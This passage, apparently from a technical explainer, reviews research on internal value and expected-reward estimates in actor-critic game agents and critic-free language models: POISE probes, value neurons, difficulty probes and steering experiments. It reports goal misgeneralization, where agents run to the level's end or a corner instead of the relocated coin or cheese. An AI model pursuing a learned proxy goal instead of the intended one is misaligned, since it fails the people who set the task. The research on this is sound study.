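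The architecture makes this explanation more plausible. The actor and critic shared the convolutional network that processed the image and differed only in the layers above it. The actor also didn't use the critic's output to choose actions, so there was no mechanism to make the two agree during the test.

Missing comparisons can't fully explain the disagreement between the actor and the critic. The training data were equally compatible with an actor that approaches the wall from either side, so explaining why the actor learned a direction instead of a destination also requires an account of its inductive bias. The gap in the data made the disagreement possible, and the inductive biases of the actor and critic influenced how each behaved there.

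A new experiment could measure how much each contributes. Researchers could start a small share of training episodes on the far side of a permeable wall, with the coin at the wall, so that moving left is best. Using separate actor and critic networks, they would train both on these episodes in one group and only the critic in the other. They would then test both groups on new levels with a permeable wall and no coin beside it.

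If only the actors trained on the new episodes turned back, missing action comparisons would explain most of the original disagreement. If those actors learned to move left in the training levels but still ran on in new ones, while their critics still favoured the wall, a difference in inductive bias would be the better explanation.

Other teams have reproduced the actor's side of these results. *Goal Misgeneralization*, a project page with selected videos, shows a CoinRun agent that goes to the end of the level instead of to a relocated coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a maze in which a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in a corner. The researchers separately scored their agents on reaching the corner, a reward they never used in training. The results suggested that agents that missed the relocated cheese could still navigate to the corner. Neither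 source compares an actor with its critic in a situation where the two could differ.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) found that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer of an actor tracked the location of the cheese, which the agent was rewarded for reaching. Replacing their activations with those from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the agent's behaviour, so the network used this information. The cheese's location helps to determine the best move, but it also determines the distance to the reward, which a critic would need. The finding therefore shows that an actor can represent the source of its reward, but not that it represents a state value.

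*Represented but Not Used* (2026) tested the link between value and action in agents built on language models. It estimated the value of each action in a pair from 40 sampled continuations, then trained a linear classifier to predict which action was better from the model's activations before it acted. The activations contained information about which action was better, but this ordering did not determine the model's policy. Simple baselines with no learned value representation also captured much of the tasks' structure, so a successful classifier is not by itself strong evidence of an internal value estimate.

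## Reward prediction inside language models trained without a critic

All the game-playing agents had a critic, and even one in a separate network could influence the actor, because its estimates entered the advantages through bootstrapping. Many language models are now trained without a critic. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) recounts that developers used to pair the model with a critic, typically a copy of the model that outputs a single number, but later switched to using the average reward of a group of answers as the baseline, which is simpler to run and often works better than a poorly fitted critic.

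Language models trained without a critic are a useful test of the argument from baseline invariance, because the network receives neither a critic's gradient nor a critic's estimate in place of a real reward. If the network still contains an accurate estimate of its expected reward, that information must come from something other than value training.

### What eight answers teach

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a math problem, and a grader gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0. If six are correct, the average reward is 0.75, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 and each wrong answer has an advantage of 0 − 0.75 = −0.75.

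| Correct answers out of 8 | Average reward | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none to update |
| 6 | 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | none to update | 0 |

The prompt with eight correct answers and the prompt with none differ as much as two prompts can in expected reward, yet neither produces an update. Using leave-one-out averages as the baseline doesn't change this. DAPO, a popular refinement of GRPO, discards such prompts.

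The prompts with six and two correct answers produce updates of equal total weight. Six correct answers weighted 0.25 each add up to 1.5, as do two weighted 0.75 each. On both prompts, the update raises the probability of the correct answers and lowers that of the wrong ones by the same overall amount, although the model succeeds three times as often on the first prompt. The update does not require the network to record which prompt was easier.

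### Reading expected reward from the network

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, found that the network records much of this anyway. Their training method, POISE (Policy Optimization with Internal State Value Estimation), uses a linear probe to predict the expected reward for a prompt, then uses the prediction as the baseline.

The probe reads one answer at a time, together with its prompt. For Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, its inputs are

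- the average hidden state (the numbers that one layer of the network computes at each token) over the last ten tokens of the prompt
- the same average over the last ten tokens of the model's reasoning
- three averages of token entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens

The probe is a ridge regression (a linear regression that penalizes large weights) on these 5,123 numbers. Its target is the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt, so it learns to predict how well the model generally does on that prompt, not whether the current answer is right.

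Choi and colleagues tested the probe on four models and five sets of tasks. For comparison, they trained a critic for each model, starting from the model's weights. The probe and the critic both learned from 4,096 examples, then predicted the average reward of eight answers to each new prompt. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured reward, with the probe first and the critic second.

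| Task set | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-Math (mathematics) | 0.87 / 0.68 | 0.83 / 0.72 | 0.78 / 0.44 | 0.66 / 0.50 |
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | 0.61 / 0.38 | 0.83 / 0.59 | 0.81 / 0.46 | 0.81 / 0.53 |
| AceCoder (coding) | 0.61 / 0.06 | 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.80 / 0.69 | 0.62 / 0.60 |
| ToolDial (tool calling) | 0.84 / 0.44 | 0.67 / 0.34 | 0.84 / 0.66 | 0.84 / 0.75 |
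| IF-RLVR (instruction following) | 0.64 / 0.15 | 0.56 / 0.55 | 0.60 / 0.72 | 0.67 / 0.34 |

The probe had a higher correlation than the critic in 18 of the 20 cases and a smaller error in 16. Across all 20, the probe's predictions missed the measured reward by about 0.18 on average, and the critic's by about 0.25.

These results show that a linear readout can recover expected reward from networks of very different sizes, but not that a linear probe is better than a critic in general. The probe had an advantage because its input included an answer, while the critic's input was only the prompt. The critic also had few examples for a model of its size, and it learned almost nothing on the coding tasks with Qwen3-4B.

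The table is also only an indirect test of critic-free training. The two DeepSeek models, for example, learned by imitating a larger model's answers, so reinforcement learning never updated them directly. The POISE training runs are a more direct test, because the probe supplies the baseline but its fitting error never changes the network's weights.

In the run with Qwen3-4B, the average reward rose from about 0.45 to 0.65 in the first 100 steps. Every 40 steps, Choi and colleagues compared the probe's predictions with the average reward of eight fresh answers to each validation prompt, and both the correlation and the error stayed stable. On the training batches, the error was between about 0.28 and 0.33 and trended slightly upward. Even a perfect predictor can have an error this large, because the target there is the reward of a single answer, which is always 0 or 1. If the model succeeds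 80% of the time, a perfect prediction of 0.8 is off by 0.2 in 80% of cases and by 0.8 in the rest, for an average error of 0.32.

POISE refits the probe on recent answers at every step, so the probe's stable accuracy means that expected reward could still be read from the network as the policy changed. The directions in the network that carry it may have shifted.

### Why each baseline comes from a different answer

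The model writes two answers to each prompt, and the baseline for each answer is the probe's prediction from the other answer. A prediction made from an answer partly reflects whether that answer is correct, so using it as the baseline for the same answer would violate the independence condition.

Suppose the probe predicts a reward of 0.9 after a correct answer and 0.3 after a wrong one. The answer's own reward then has a weight of 0.6 in the prediction, so using the prediction as that answer's baseline would remove 60% of the expected update.

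Qwen3-4B started with an average score of 25.8 on seven mathematics competitions. POISE raised it to 50.1, but only to 40.7 when the baseline for each answer came from that same answer.

A second answer has a cost, because the model could have spent it on a new prompt. For a batch of B answers with m answers per prompt, Choi and colleagues show that the variance of the gradient is

(W + m × D)/B

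where W is the variance between answers to the same prompt and D is the variance between prompts. If W is 9 and D is 1, going from eight answers per prompt to two reduces the variance from 17/B to 11/B, provided the baseline is equally good. Group averages need many answers to be accurate, whereas the probe needs only two.

POISE's gains over other methods were modest. Across 17 benchmarks, it averaged 58.1 with Qwen3-4B, compared with 56.8 for DAPO and 57.2 for PPO with a full-size critic that also read partial answers.

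### What the prompt reveals and what the reasoning adds

Choi and colleagues also fitted probes to each kind of input separately, using Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems.

| Input to the probe | Correlation with measured reward | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Hidden states at the end of the prompt | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Average token entropy | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| Hidden states at the end of the reasoning | 0.82 | 0.13 |
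| Prompt states, reasoning states and entropy | 0.83 | 0.12 |

Measured by squared correlation, the model's hidden states account for about a third of the variation in reward before it writes anything and about two thirds after it has reasoned. The probe's prompt-only correlation of 0.57 is below the 0.68 that the critic reached from prompts in a similar test, so the probe seems to outperform the critic only when it can use the answer.

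Part of the information the reasoning adds may be whether that one attempt succeeded. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a probe that detected only whether a single answer was correct would reach a correlation of 0.58 with the prompt's true success rate.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, found a similar difference between prompts and finished answers. They measured how often a probe scored a prompt the model went on to answer correctly above one it got wrong. Guessing would give 0.5. Before the first token of the answer, the probe averaged 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks. At the end of the answer, in a separate test on other mathematics problems, it mostly stayed above 0.8.

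Question length, a much simpler predictor, averaged 0.62, not far below the probe's 0.67, and beat the probe on both benchmarks for one of the models. Xu and colleagues also reported the probe's score at whichever number of inputs worked best, which somewhat inflates it. The prompt's hidden states do contain information about expected reward, but much of it may reflect simple features of the question.

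### Difficulty learned in pretraining

One explanation is that the model already had this information before reinforcement learning began. Internet text contains many clues to a problem's difficulty, such as the name of a competition or the length of a worked solution, and learning these clues would help a model predict text. Comparing probes before and after reinforcement learning would test this.

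Xu and colleagues ran one such comparison on what they call value neurons, the individual coordinates of the hidden state that their probe relied on most. They compared a base model, Qwen-2.5-7B, with two models that other teams had made from it by reinforcement learning. Among the top 1% of coordinates, the base model shared about 45% with each of the trained models, whereas chance would give about 1%. Both training pipelines apparently kept much of the structure already present in the base model.

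In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained prompt-only probes on 60 models, including many base models. For competition mathematics, the probes' predictions had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.88 with difficulty ratings based on human results. The correlation was nearly the same for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B (0.860) and the version tuned to follow instructions (0.864). For programming problems, however, it rose from 0.62 to 0.76, so later training can improve these estimates.

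They then followed one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, through training with a version of GRPO. Probes for human-rated difficulty stayed stable or improved, but probes for difficulty ratings based on how often other language models succeed got worse in most layers, by up to half.

Neither rating is the model's own expected reward, which rises as the model improves while the human rating stays the same. The results support the idea that the estimate of difficulty comes from pretraining, but they do not show how the network comes to reflect its own changing success rate. To find out, researchers could measure each checkpoint's success rate on a fixed set of prompts and fit a new probe to those rates for each checkpoint.

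In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) reach a similar conclusion from a different kind of experiment. They trained language models in a maze with no meaningful words in it and extracted the directions in the network that distinguish rewarded from punished runs. On unrelated tasks, the punishment direction promoted words for failure and impossibility. They argue that the base model already contained an estimate of how well things are going, and that reinforcement learning made use of it.

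Post-training can still change what such an estimate responds to. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) identified a direction in Qwen3-8B that reflects whether the model's current attempt is likely to succeed. They simulated 300 games in which a player guesses a hidden rule for rewriting paragraphs, then subtracted the average hidden state just before the text satisfied the rule from the average just after. Among ordinary user prompts, narrowly specified requests, such as extracting a figure from a passage, scored high along this direction, and politically sensitive questions scored low. The base model showed no such pattern.

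### Features that help to choose a method

A model also has to recognise what kind of problem it faces to pick a method, and some kinds are harder than others. A probe could therefore predict reward from features the model uses to pick a method, as it could from the assembly-line inspector's "accept" and "reject" states.

In long answers, the model may need to estimate a form of value to decide what to do next. Suppose it is halfway through a solution and can either continue, with a 30% chance of success, or start again, with a 50% chance. If it does each half the time, the advantages are −0.1 for continuing and +0.1 for starting again. The advantages would be the same on an easier problem with chances of 70% and 90%. The policy gradient therefore rewards estimating whether this attempt is going worse than a fresh one would, but not how easy the problem is.

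Jiang and colleagues tested whether a model uses such information by adding their direction to Qwen3-8B's hidden states as it worked. On competition mathematics, pushing toward high value made the model less likely to backtrack and correct itself, and more likely to judge that a partial solution would succeed. Pushing toward low value had the opposite effects. In coding tasks, pushing toward high value led to shorter programs with fewer comments. The direction therefore affects whether the model persists with an approach, which is the kind of choice in the example above.

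Lugoloobi and Russell added their difficulty direction in the same way. Pushing Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B toward "easy" made it write shorter answers and more code, and raised its accuracy. This suggests a link between difficulty and the method the model uses. But without the push, the model often repeated one word until it reached its length limit, so some of the gain may have come from stopping that repetition.

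Xu and colleagues came closest to removing all value information. They set the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer of a model to zero, and its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates changed accuracy by less than two points. On two tests of factual recall, accuracy changed by less than four points.

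They interpret the contrast as a sign that the neurons are specific to reward, but warn that the evidence is preliminary. The contrast could also arise because mathematics solutions take many steps, while recall questions need only short answers. A fault that spoils 1% of steps would ruin about 63% of 100-step solutions. The experiment also removes all the information in those coordinates, including any unrelated to reward. A more precise test would remove only the direction that a value probe reads from the hidden state, and compare the effect with that of removing other directions of similar size.

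### Uncertainty in the output probabilities

The simplest explanation is that a model's output probabilities already reveal much about its expected reward. When the model is about to fail, it often spreads probability across several next tokens. The hidden states determine those probabilities, so a probe can detect this spread from them even if the model computes no separate estimate of value.

In the experiments by Choi and colleagues, average token entropy alone accounted for about 61% of the variation in reward, and adding the hidden states of the prompt and the reasoning raised this to about 70%. Most of what the full probe predicts is therefore available from the outputs. The hidden states still helped in training, where the average score on the mathematics competitions was 46.3 with an entropy-only baseline and 50.1 with the full probe.

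Entropy is harder to use before the answer begins. Xu and colleagues tried predicting success from the model's confidence in its first token, and the predictor averaged 0.48, no better than guessing. But many answers open with a stock phrase regardless of the problem, so confidence in the first token indicates little about uncertainty later on. A more informative test would be whether the prompt's hidden states still predict reward among answers with the same average entropy.

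These explanations can all be partly true. Pretraining provides a sense of difficulty, reinforcement learning can train the model to use it to decide when to change approach, and uncertainty about the next token overlaps with both. None of these explanations requires an update that rewards accurate predictions of value.

### Reading an estimate and acting on it

The POISE probe predicts a prompt's expected reward, which is the same whichever answer the model goes on to write, so this value cannot guide the choice between answers. To pursue reward using an internal estimate, a policy would need estimates that differ between its options, and it would have to favour the options with higher estimates.

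Networks do contain information of that kind. Xu and colleagues trained a second probe to predict how much each paragraph of a solution raises or lowers the chance of success. They then had the model write four candidates for each next paragraph and kept the one that the probe scored highest. Averaged over three models, accuracy on mathematics problems was 72.3%, against 66.1% when they picked a candidate at random. This gain suggests that the models were not already using the information to select their steps as effectively as the probe could.

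Jiang and colleagues tested the link to choice more directly. They asked Qwen3-8B to pick one word from a list and artificially raised the value of one of the words. The model picked that word about 38% of the time without the change and no more often with it. A second direction, built from the contrast between text before and after the first positive feedback in the guessing game, raised the rate from 37.7% to 44.1%.

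After models were separately trained to prefer a particular word, that word scored higher along both directions in their answers. A probe along either direction would have detected the preference, but only the intervention showed which direction could change what the model picked.
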